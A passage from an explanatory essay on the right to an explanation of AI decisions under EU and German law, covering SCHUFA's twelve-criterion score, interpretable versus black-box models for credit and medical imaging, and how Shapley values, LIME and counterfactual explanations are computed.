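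The GDPR helps patients in fewer cases than it helps loan applicants. A radiologist reads every image and writes the report, so the diagnosis does not rely solely on automated processing. However, the network sets the order of the reading list without anyone checking it. If a patient with a collapsed lung waited five hours because her score was low, she could argue that the network had made a decision that affected her significantly. The hospital would reply that sorting a queue is not a decision about her. If she won, the hospital would have to give her an explanation. It would also need her explicit consent or a suitable public-interest law, because the network processes health data.

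Patients can still request a copy of their data. In case C-307/22, decided in October 2023, the Court of Justice held that they are entitled to a free first copy of their medical records and don't have to say why they want it. If the hospital stores the network's scores and the coloured image, the patient can ask for those too. She will learn that the network scored a collapsed lung at 0.04, but not why. If the hospital deletes the scores once the radiologist has finished, she may receive none of this information.

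National law mainly governs informed consent. Germany's Civil Code requires doctors to explain a procedure's nature, risks, urgency and prospects, along with real alternatives. These duties concern what a doctor proposes to do to the patient, so they don't clearly cover software that sorts a radiologist's reading list. They would more plausibly apply if using the software changed the patient's risk, for example if the hospital stopped having a radiologist read low-scoring images.

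Since 2021, France's Public Health Code has required health professionals who use a medical device containing machine learning to make sure that the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, about the resulting interpretation. Designers of such devices must make sure that users can understand how the systems work. The French rule gives the patient information that Article 26(11) does not entitle her to, but not an explanation of why the network reached its result.

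A patient who has suffered harm may learn more in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. Going to court is slow and expensive, and it doesn't help someone who only wants to understand a diagnosis.

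The gap matters less when the doctor does the job well. A radiologist can tell a patient that a thin line near the edge of the lung shows trapped air, which is a better explanation than any the network could supply. But if the radiologist missed the line because the network gave the image a low score, the radiologist won't mention that in the report or the explanation. The patient has no right to learn how the network influenced the reading, although Article 86 lets a borrower or insurance customer ask about this "role of the AI system".

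### Reasons or a description of the computation?

Górski mainly argues that people affected by a decision need a justification. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the result, not to describe the activity of her neurons. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report the expert's conclusion. Górski argues that a bank should likewise set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, and show how they led to the refusal, rather than simply pass on a score or a list of weights.

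Consumer complaints support part of this. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints about falling SCHUFA scores. One person whose rating had dropped to "good" without any obvious change in his finances called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Another, who had more than €300,000 readily available, couldn't understand his rating. Both want to know why the factors that lowered their scores should count against people in their position, and a list of weights would not explain this.

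Górski also cites research in which lawyers struggled to interpret text highlighted by LIME, SHAP and similar methods. Raw technical output can therefore confuse even educated readers, but these were professionals looking at legal documents. A refused borrower who reads "without the missed payment, we would have approved your loan" has a much easier task. That sentence is a technical explanation in ordinary language, and Górski himself says people find it useful when a method tells them what they could change.

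A bank can write a convincing justification without knowing why the network refused the applicant. Suppose the network refused her because of a missed payment on her record, but the bank tells her that her income is low in relation to the loan. That may be true, and the bank's lending rules may accept it as a reason to refuse. But she could find a better-paid job, apply again and get the same result. If the missed payment was recorded by mistake, she would not know to challenge it.

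The comparison with judges is weaker than it looks because the network's estimate stays at 14 per cent however poor the bank's reasons are. A judge is supposed to change a conclusion if she can't find good reasons for it, and an appeal court can overturn a judgment whose reasons don't hold. A justification constrains the bank only if a loan officer has the power to approve the application when the reasons fail. The review under Article 18(8) of the Directive could provide that check if the officer does more than run the network again.

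The American case *Loomis v. Wisconsin* shows the risk of accepting justification alone. A court used COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing a man. As Górski recounts, the courts allowed the program's method to remain secret because there were separate reasons for the sentence. Even if those reasons were sound, they could not show whether the score had influenced the judge or whether it was accurate.

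Górski rejects a purely technical explanation and argues for a broad right to both technical explanation and legal justification, a more moderate conclusion than his title suggests. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* directly supports the right to a technical explanation, because it requires the controller to describe the principles it actually applied. Support for a right to legal justification is weaker. The 2018 data protection guidelines call for reasons why the categories of data are relevant, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice has now held that the GDPR does not require an account of a scoring model's scientific soundness.

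To give a refused applicant a good answer, the bank must first find out which factor most affected the network's estimate, using a method that is faithful to the network. It can then explain why that factor, such as a missed payment, is a fair reason to refuse a loan of that size. If it cannot defend the factor, as might happen with part-time work or a postcode, it has found a fault in its network and should not look for a better-sounding reason.

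### Changes to the GDPR and German law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a part of its Digital Omnibus separate from the AI Act changes adopted in July 2026. One of these amendments, which are still pending, would make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. A bank could rely on this ground even if a person could have made the same decision. More banks might then stop using loan officers for borderline cases, which would bring more refusals under Article 22, giving more applicants a right to an explanation.

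Another proposed change would let controllers refuse requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Borrowers and patients often want information because they are considering a legal claim. Loschelder reports that the insurer in the German tariff case objected to its customer's request on similar grounds. If the amendment passes, banks and hospitals will probably raise this objection more often, and courts will have to decide whether preparing a lawsuit counts as abuse.

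Since 20 November 2026, a new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has also regulated scoring. Article 22 of the GDPR lets countries authorise automated decisions by law if they provide safeguards, and Germany did so in the act that implements the Consumer Credit Directive. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, supported the aim of legal certainty after the 2023 SCHUFA ruling but said in February that the draft failed to achieve it. It objected in particular to a complete ban on using address data.

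Such a ban would protect applicants without requiring them to discover the problem and contest it themselves. An explanation alone can't do this, because an agency could accurately tell a person that her street had lowered her score and keep using that information.

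## Choosing between an interpretable model and a neural network

The bank struggles to explain the refusal to the applicant largely because it chose a neural network. If it had used an interpretable model, it could have read the reasons directly from the model's decision rule. The AI Act leaves the choice of model to the provider.

### Points tables

Lenders have used points tables, also called scorecards, for decades. Osterrieder (2025) teaches the usual method in lectures on credit scoring. The bank takes raw data on past borrowers, turns them into usable inputs, drops those that predict little and fits a logistic regression, which gives each remaining input a weight. It can then scale and round the weights so that anyone can add them up.

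The invented table below adds three facts to the earlier example of missed payments and card use. More points mean more risk.

| Fact about the applicant | Points | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 30 | 30 |
| Uses more than 80 per cent of her card limit | 20 | 20 |
| Started her job less than a year ago | 10 | 10 |
| Spends over a third of her income on loan repayments | 15 | 0 |
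| Has savings worth three months' income | −10 | −10 |

She scores 50, and the bank refuses anyone who reaches 45. Every 20 points double the odds of default, so the table also gives a probability *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.0347 × points − 3.757

Her 50 points correspond to an 11.7 per cent risk, and she can work out by hand how changes would affect the bank's decision. Without the missed payment, she would have 20 points and a 4.5 per cent risk, and the bank would approve the loan automatically. If she brought her card use below 80 per cent, she would have 30 points and a 6.2 per cent risk, and her application would go to a loan officer.

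The table is crude, though. Going from 79 to 81 per cent of the card limit adds 20 points to her score, but going from 81 to 100 adds none. The table also adds the same 20 points for heavy card use regardless of the applicant's other details, whereas in the miniature network the effect of card use depended on missed payments.

### One curve for each input

An additive model replaces the bands with curves. For the bank's 40 inputs, it has the form

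ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₀(*x*₄₀)

where *b* is a constant and each *f* is a curve that the bank can print as a graph. Caruana's pneumonia model, in which doctors could see the asthma pattern, is of this type. A common version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, goes through the inputs one at a time, over and over, and on each pass adjusts one curve slightly to reduce the remaining error. To explain a refusal, the bank reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value. The heights and the constant add up exactly to the model's result.

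The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs. A term for card use and missed payments would reproduce the miniature network perfectly, because those are the network's only two inputs. But forty inputs make 780 possible pairs, each with its own graph. That is too many to read, so the bank would have to keep only the few pairs that matter most.

Curves can also mislead when inputs are correlated. If card use and total debt nearly always rise together, training may assign the effect to either of them, or make one curve too steep and slope the other the wrong way to compensate. The graphs still show accurately how the model uses each input, but they are a poor guide to how borrowers behave.

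### Named concepts and stored examples

An additive model with one curve for each of a million pixels would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Researchers have instead built networks that must compute an intermediate result people can read before producing an answer.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. The first part of the network estimates ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second part grades the arthritis using only those ten estimates. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that estimate, and the grade changes accordingly. A similar network for detecting a collapsed lung might estimate whether there is a visible line at the lung's edge and whether blood vessels are absent beyond it.

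The other approach compares the image with stored examples. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) describe a network that keeps typical patches from its training images, scores how closely parts of a new image resemble each one, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. The radiologist sees the matching patches side by side.

Only the last step of either design is interpretable. A network still estimates whether there are bone spurs, or whether two patches are alike, and it can use the wrong cue. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the estimate for a concept often depended on unrelated parts of the image. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that saving an image in a compressed format could change which stored examples a network rated as similar to it, although people saw no difference. So a hospital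 that buys such a system still has a black box to test, but it can test ten named outputs instead of one and compare each with what a radiologist sees.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She begins by arguing that if a post-hoc explanation matched the network in every case, a bank could use the explanation as its model and discard the network. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some applicants. If it agrees with the network nine times out of ten, one applicant in ten gets a false account of the decision, and neither the applicant nor the loan officer knows which accounts are false.

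Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, many different models predict about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. Her example is a rule with three conditions, based on age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, the secret program in the *Loomis* case. Simple models also make errors in the data easier to catch. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 facts, and a typing error in one of them may change a score without anyone noticing.

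Cynthia Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a weaker rule, under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The AI Act contains neither rule, but the technical documentation is an obvious place to report that accuracy.

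The usual reply is that her argument depends on the inputs. A pixel, a word or one card payment among thousands has no fixed meaning on its own. In *E.T.-RNN*, Babaev, Savchenko and colleagues (2019) trained a network directly on the card transactions of loan applicants at a large European bank. It clearly outperformed the standard methods they compared it with, and a pilot made money for the bank. A table of 40 facts discards the order and timing of those payments, so no model that uses only the table can recover them.

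Rudin can answer that the bank should identify the pattern the network uses and turn it into a named input, such as "income fell by a fifth in six months". That will often work, but it takes skilled people and time, and some patterns may have no name. Size is also a difficulty, because a loan officer would need help to use an additive model with 40 curves and 30 pair terms, even though it is interpretable by definition.

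Her argument is strong for the credit network, whose inputs already have names. It is weaker for the X-ray network, because the models she would replace it with are also partly black boxes.

### Accuracy on credit data

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on twenty tabular datasets from various fields. Across 68,500 training runs, it found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

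Results on loans are similar. For a public challenge in 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 applications for home equity credit and asked teams to build a black-box model and explain it. Rudin and Radin recount in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that Rudin's team didn't need a black box because a fully interpretable model was about as accurate. In *Deep learning for credit scoring: Do or don't?* (2021), Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues found that deep networks did no better on credit data than shallow ones. The best method was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and is also a black box.

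Complex models are sometimes more accurate than interpretable ones. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted defaults on millions of American mortgages. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of about 0.86, against 0.85 for logistic regression. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the random forest.

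These comparisons may also be out of date. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented a network, trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, that beat carefully tuned tree methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A bank that last compared models in 2021 should repeat the comparison.

### Accuracy on medical images

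In the knee study, the concept model's typical error was 0.42 grades and an ordinary network's was 0.44, so basing the prediction on ten concepts did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers replaced two of the estimated concepts with the correct values, the error fell to about 0.3. But the ten concepts cover most of what defines the grade, so arthritis is an unusually favourable case for a concept model.

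Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a similar result with photographs of the retina. Their network scores small patches separately and adds up the scores, so a map of the patch scores shows the actual calculation. They trained it on 34,350 images to detect early eye damage from diabetes. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time, comparable to a standard network, and it also performed well on ten datasets from other sources. This design suits a disease that appears as tiny spots, but it would be much less suitable for detecting an enlarged heart, because no small patch contains the heart's full width.

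The choice is harder in breast cancer screening, where using an interpretable model can mean a large loss in predictive performance. Mirai is a black box that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop cancer within five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) built *AsymMirai*, which relies only on differences between the left and right breast, and tested both models on mammograms from more than 80,000 patients. AsymMirai's AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai.

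All three comparisons used ordinary test data, on which a model can score well by using shortcuts. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on chest X-rays and skin images where a misleading cue, such as the patient's sex, was correlated with the diagnosis in training but not afterwards. A model restricted to concepts from the medical literature beat ordinary fine-tuned networks by 32.4 per cent on average. These conditions were deliberately difficult, and a hospital may never meet any as bad. Still, part of a black box's lead on a test set that resembles its training data may come from cues it should not use.

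### What one point is worth

A one-point difference in accuracy is not equivalent to a one-point difference in AUC. Lenders usually compare AUCs because a bank that predicts no defaults at all is still 95 per cent accurate if 5 per cent of borrowers default.

Suppose 100,000 people apply in a year, 5,000 of them would default, and the bank approves 80,000. If the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width, the bank would approve about 2,150 of the future defaulters using a model with an AUC of 0.78, and about 2,060 using one with an AUC of 0.79. The higher AUC would prevent about 90 defaults, which at a loss of €5,000 each is worth about €450,000 a year. That would pay for only a few people to run and check explanations of a black-box model.

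The bank also has to be sure that a one-point (0.01) difference in AUC is real. On 10,000 test loans with 500 defaults, chance alone can move a measured AUC of 0.78 by about 2.4 points in either direction. Testing both models on the same loans narrows the uncertainty about the difference, but often not enough to confirm or rule out a one-point gap.

If the X-ray network processes 50,000 images a year and 500 of them show a collapsed lung, raising its detection rate by one percentage point moves five more patients up the reading list. Lowering its false-positive rate by one percentage point gives radiologists 495 fewer false alarms. Because a radiologist reads every image anyway, the five patients would otherwise have waited longer but would probably still have been diagnosed. In a hospital that left low-scoring images unread, those five patients could die if the network missed them.

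### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, the German credit agency that the courts had pressed to explain its scores, introduced a new one based on twelve criteria. The old method used about 250 data attributes, according to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA calls the new score the "world's first completely transparent score" for credit checks. It runs from 100 to 999, and higher is better. These five criteria account for 655 of the 999 points:

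| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100, just after settling one | 264, none on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 0, three or more | 117, none |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0, four or more | 99, none or one |
| Time at current address | 0, up to seven months | 94, 20 years or more |
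| Age of oldest credit card | 0, under six months | 81, 15 years or more |

SCHUFA's score is a points table, so a person can calculate it by looking up the points for each criterion and adding them. SCHUFA provides a free online account that shows the data and the formula. While a default remains unpaid, however, SCHUFA reports the default instead of calculating a score.

Publishing how points are assigned lets people see effects they could once only suspect. Moving house after 20 years lowers a person's score by 94 points, only slightly less than the 112 points lost for a default settled two years ago. SCHUFA explains that a person with no credit card gets 24 points. Getting a first card reduces this to 0 for six months, after which it rises to 14, and even after a year it is only 23. These figures don't include the effect of the inquiry that comes with the card application.

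SCHUFA says its score counts how long someone has lived at their current address because people who moved recently run into payment difficulties more often. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), one consumer asks what his flat has to do with his finances. Another found that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of time at his address. He could spot the error because he knew this criterion counted, but SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence.

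It is hard to judge how the change affected predictive accuracy. SCHUFA has said publicly, including to Huertas's readers, that accuracy remains high and that business customers' tests confirm it, but it gave no figure. heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, written before the launch, gives more detail. SCHUFA's head of decision strategies explained that newer data alone would have improved the score significantly. The agency then removed most of the interactions between factors, along with factors that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, and accuracy fell back to roughly the old level. By its own account, SCHUFA gave up an improvement in accuracy to make the score explainable. It also reported that 83 per cent of people would stay in the same score class, 9 per cent would rise and 8 per cent would fall, but these figures show only how much the ranking changed, not whether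 it improved.

SCHUFA's old scores also came from logistic regression, not a neural network. The agency rejected more complex AI models because they would have been harder to explain. Even though the formula was simple, applicants couldn't understand the old scores because SCHUFA kept the weights secret, let factors interact and ran more than 50 scores side by side.

The next dispute was about the number of scores. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that banks could also buy a separate mortgage score, with different criteria and weights. According to the summary of their findings in *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), SCHUFA had offered the mortgage score since summer 2025, and banks requested it about 300 times a week. Some large customers could also get extra data from a pool of 40 items, such as the number of a person's existing loans.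 SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new score replaces only six industry scores.

IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) defends the banks' need for such tools, since a €500,000 mortgage requires a different assessment from a €5,000 loan, but accuses SCHUFA of damaging the trust it had just begun to earn. The criticism is fair, because SCHUFA advertises that individuals and companies now see the same score, which is true only if the company uses the standard one. Huertas notes that about a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had switched by March 2026. Mortgage applicants, who borrow the most, have no right to an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive.

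Banks that build their own models can make the same mistake. If a bank used the SCHUFA score as one of 40 inputs to its neural network for credit risk, an applicant could recalculate that score exactly and still not know why the network estimated her risk at 14 per cent.

### A decision procedure

An interpretable model should be the default when a person can name every input, when the decision can deny someone something important, and when the organisation owes that person reasons. All three hold for the credit network. The provider can then work through these steps:

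1. Build a points table first, then an additive model with a few pair terms. Give them the same data and as much effort as the network. A neglected scorecard from 2016 is not a fair opponent.
2. Compare all the models on cases from a later year, and for medical systems from another hospital. Work out how uncertain the difference is.
3. Convert the difference into loans or patients, and check which groups get the benefit.
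4. If the network's lead is within the uncertainty, choose the interpretable model. If the lead is clear, look for what the network has found, add it as a named input and compare again.
5. Keep the network only if a worthwhile lead remains and its explanations pass tests of fidelity.

For images, the device company should first ask whether a measurement is enough to detect the condition, as it is for an enlarged heart. For pneumonia and collapsed lungs, the company can reasonably start with a network, but it should also train a concept-based or patch-based version and compare the two on images where known shortcuts, such as chest drains, are no longer correlated with the disease.

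A provider that rejects the interpretable model should list in the technical file the versions it tried, who built them, and how each performed on the same test cases, including the results for subgroups. An inspector can't check a general claim that neural networks are more accurate, so the file should state how many more defaults the network avoids, or how many more patients it finds sooner, with the uncertainty in that figure. It should also describe how the provider will explain the network's outputs and what that will cost. Finally, it should set a date for repeating the comparison, because both kinds of model improve and a bank's borrowers change.

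## Explaining a credit refusal

A bank that keeps its neural network after comparing it with simpler models still has to find out why the network produced the estimate that led to a particular person's refusal. It can use feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the estimate, and counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have led the bank to approve the loan.

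A second invented lender uses a network with only three inputs, so the arithmetic can be done by hand. The lender automatically refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default within a year is 20 per cent or more. One applicant has missed two payments in the past year, owes a lot for her income and has had credit for only 14 months. The network estimates her risk at 30 per cent. It estimates 10 per cent for a typical applicant, who has no missed payments, moderate debt and a ten-year credit history.

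An attribution has to account for the 20 points between the two. The lender therefore runs the network on every mixture of her values and the typical ones:

| Inputs that take her values | Estimated risk (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Missed payments | 22 |
| Debt | 14 |
| Short history | 12 |
| Missed payments and debt | 27 |
| Missed payments and short history | 23 |
| Debt and short history | 17 |
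| All three | 30 |

### Sharing out the 20 points

Her missed payments would add 12 percentage points to a typical applicant's risk, raising it from 10 to 22 per cent. They would add 13 points to the risk of someone who already had her debt and short history, raising it from 17 to 30 per cent. There is no obvious reason to prefer one figure to the other.

The Shapley value avoids the choice by averaging. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players fairly among them. Here the players are the inputs, which switch one at a time from the typical value to hers. Three inputs can switch in six different orders:

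| Order of switching | Missed payments add | Debt adds | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, debt, history | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Payments, history, debt | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Debt, payments, history | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Debt, history, payments | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| History, payments, debt | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| History, debt, payments | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| **Average** | **12.3** | **5.3** | **2.3** |

The averages add up to 20. For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

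φ_*i* = Σ_*S* [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *S* runs through every set of the other inputs, including the empty set, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the estimate when only the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs switch before *i*. For missed payments, the formula gives 12/3 + 13/6 + 11/6 + 13/3, which is 12.3 again.

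*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the main argument for using this average. It shows that, among explanations that assign one number to each input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof starts from a finished table like the one above, and the lender has to decide what goes into it.

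### Compared with whom?

The lender compared her with a typical applicant. It could instead have compared her with approved applicants who share her heavy debt and short history but have missed no payments. The network estimates their risk at 17 per cent, 13 percentage points below hers, and missed payments account for the whole difference. Debt, which was the second most important reason in the first comparison, is not a reason in this one, although neither the network nor the applicant has changed.

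This happens with real loan data too. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, examined a model trained on loans from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. The model predicted a 28 per cent risk of default for a borrower with a high income, enough for a refusal. His credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing to that figure when he was compared with all applicants, but two, two and three points when he was compared with accepted applicants. The number of accounts he had recently opened contributed the most in both comparisons.

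The main reason given for a refusal can also depend on who the applicant is compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated refusals and compared each refused applicant with people who had only just passed. When they chose the people in this group most like the applicant instead of a random sample, the main reason changed in 32 per cent of cases.

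In the most pronounced example, the applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53 per cent of her credit limit. The random sample also used 53 per cent on average, so comparing her with it made late payment the main reason. The most similar people had all paid late too but used only 27 per cent, so comparing her with them made credit use the main reason.

Lenders in the United States must state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), regulators' official examples allow lenders to find these reasons by comparing the refused applicant either with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the pass mark. The three EU rights to an explanation don't specify a comparison group.

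Merrick and Taly recommend comparing a refused applicant with accepted applicants. This suits a refusal well because she wants to know why others got a loan and she did not. Comparing her with very similar applicants is riskier because it hides every disadvantage they share with her. The lender should record its comparison group in the technical file and use the same group for everyone. Otherwise, it could pick whichever group produces the least embarrassing reason for each refusal.

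### Inputs that move together

Some of the mixtures may describe people who could not exist. Suppose a network uses an applicant's card balance, her credit limit and the percentage of the limit she has used. If the lender replaces her balance with a typical one but keeps her limit and her 90 per cent use, the three numbers are inconsistent. The network still produces an estimate, but its training included no such cases.

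The lender could avoid this by filling in each missing value from applicants who resemble her on the inputs already switched, but the attribution can then credit inputs that the network never uses. Merrick and Taly give the example of a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no women. The model does not use lifting ability, but all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it gives sex and lifting ability equal credit, which hides half of the discrimination.

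*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version depends on the purpose. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease may want to spread importance across related genes, while a refused borrower wants to know what the lender's model did.

They tested both versions on LendingClub data by ranking each applicant's inputs and replacing up to ten of them with average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that ignores correlations. That version also fits the Court of Justice's demand for the principles "actually applied", because an input the network never uses can't be one of them.

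The problem of impossible applicants remains, but the lender can reduce it by switching linked inputs together, which is why Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and use as one block. This makes the result vaguer, because the number for the block doesn't show whether the letter should mention a high balance or a low limit.

Splitting one fact across several inputs causes the opposite problem. If the hypothetical lender recorded the missed payments in three nearly identical inputs, each might receive about 4 of the 12.3 points. Debt, with 5.3 points, would then wrongly come first in the list of reasons.

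### How SHAP and LIME get their numbers

The lender needs eight runs of the network for three inputs but would need about 1.1 trillion for 40, and it would have to repeat them for every person in the reference group. SHAP therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample.

Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, runs the network on some of the mixtures and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula starts from the typical estimate and adds a fixed number of points for each input that takes the applicant's value. It must give exactly 10 per cent for the typical applicant and 30 per cent for the refused one. Every other mixture counts towards the fit with the weight

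*w* = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where *k* is the number of inputs that take her values and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of mixtures of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the fitted numbers equal the Shapley values. With three inputs, all six remaining mixtures have a weight of one third, and the best fit is again 12.3, 5.3 and 2.3. With 40 inputs, a mixture with one of her values has a weight of 0.025, and a mixture with 20 of them has less than a trillionth.

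Sampling makes explanations uncertain, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that runs with different background data can explain the same case differently. Merrick and Taly calculate a 95 per cent range as the average attribution plus or minus 1.96 × *s* / √*N*, where *N* is the number of reference cases and *s* is the spread of the attributions across them. They tried this on a model that had predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. With 100 reference cases, the 95 per cent range for the time of day's contribution was −36 to +15 rentals. A lender should enlarge its sample until the ranges make the order of the reasons clear.

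LIME fits the same kind of formula, but it gives more weight to cases near the applicant and doesn't force the formula to match the network's estimate for her. Suppose each row of the table counts twice as much for every input it shares with her. The best fit is then 12.4 points for missed payments, 5.8 for debt and 2.4 for short history. The total is about 20.6 points instead of 20, and the formula gives a risk of 29.6 per cent for her. The reasons stay in the same order here, but another weighting could change it, and LIME's usual weights are rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that with such weights LIME loses at least one of the properties that Shapley values guarantee.

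### What would have had to be different

A refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what would have got her the loan, which she cannot learn from an attribution. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Each one gives the inputs that would have had to differ, their new values and the resulting decision, with everything else unchanged. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if she had earned £45,000.

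Many changes could reverse a refusal, so they look for the smallest. A computer searches for altered inputs *x*′ that minimise

λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f* is the network, *x* the applicant's real inputs, *y*′ the desired result and *d* the distance between the real and altered inputs. The search raises λ until the network's output is close enough to *y*′. For the distance, they suggest

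*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ_*k* |*x*_*k* − *x*′_*k*| / MAD_*k*

where MAD_*k*, the median absolute deviation, measures how far input *k* usually lies from its middle value. A change of €1,000 in income then counts for less than a change of one missed payment. This formula also favours changes to a few inputs over small changes to all of them, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year results from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an unscaled distance, the search produced impossible earlier grades such as −1.6 and 8.4. With a scaled distance, it left the grades unchanged and changed the exam score, and for Black students it also changed their race to white. This proved that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual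 that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

The invented lender can read its counterfactuals from the first table:

| Input | Points attributed | Estimate if only this input were typical | Would that reverse the refusal? | Can she change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 12.3 | 17% | Yes | No |
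| Debt | 5.3 | 23% | No | Yes |
| Short history | 2.3 | 27% | No | Only by waiting |

If her debt and history were both typical, her estimate would still be 22 per cent. She could also reduce her debt below the typical level, so the lender runs the network with her debt set to zero and gets 21 per cent. The missed payments alone keep her from getting a loan, and she can't undo them.

All three inputs influenced the result, but only one would have reversed it if changed. She can't usefully act on any of them today. If the lender sent her only a list of the three reasons, the list would be accurate, but she might spend a year paying off debt in the hope of a different answer.

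In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often lists of reasons for a credit refusal mislead people. For each input, they calculated what share of the possible changes to that input alone would get the applicant approved. They then listed up to four reasons for every refusal in three public credit datasets.

With a logistic regression model on FICO's home equity credit dataset, 41.0 per cent of refused applicants could reverse the decision by changing one input. Another 36.8 per cent had to change at least two at once, and 22.2 per cent could not reverse it at all. Yet 77.3 per cent of the lists of inputs from SHAP, and 92.7 per cent of those from LIME, contained no input that would have reversed the decision by itself. On a larger dataset, the figure for SHAP was 46.8 per cent.

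These results show that a lender shouldn't present SHAP's output as advice. SHAP may still have described the model correctly, since it measures an input's influence and not what a person can do about it. Even naming an input that could change the decision may not be enough. One applicant was using 99 per cent of his available credit, and the model would have approved him at 66 per cent but not at 55. It would have approved another only if his monthly income of 4,100 had fallen by at least 581. A lender that finds cases like these should repair the model before writing to applicants.

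Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who can't change the result and alerting developers or regulators instead. An EU lender can't withhold an explanation for that reason, because the right to one doesn't depend on whether the person can improve her position. She may also be able to use the explanation to challenge a refusal based on something she can't change. In Górski's example, an applicant learns that he would have got a loan if he were 50 or younger, so he can argue that the lender discriminated against him. Similarly, the refused applicant can dispute her missed payments if the record is wrong.

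### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

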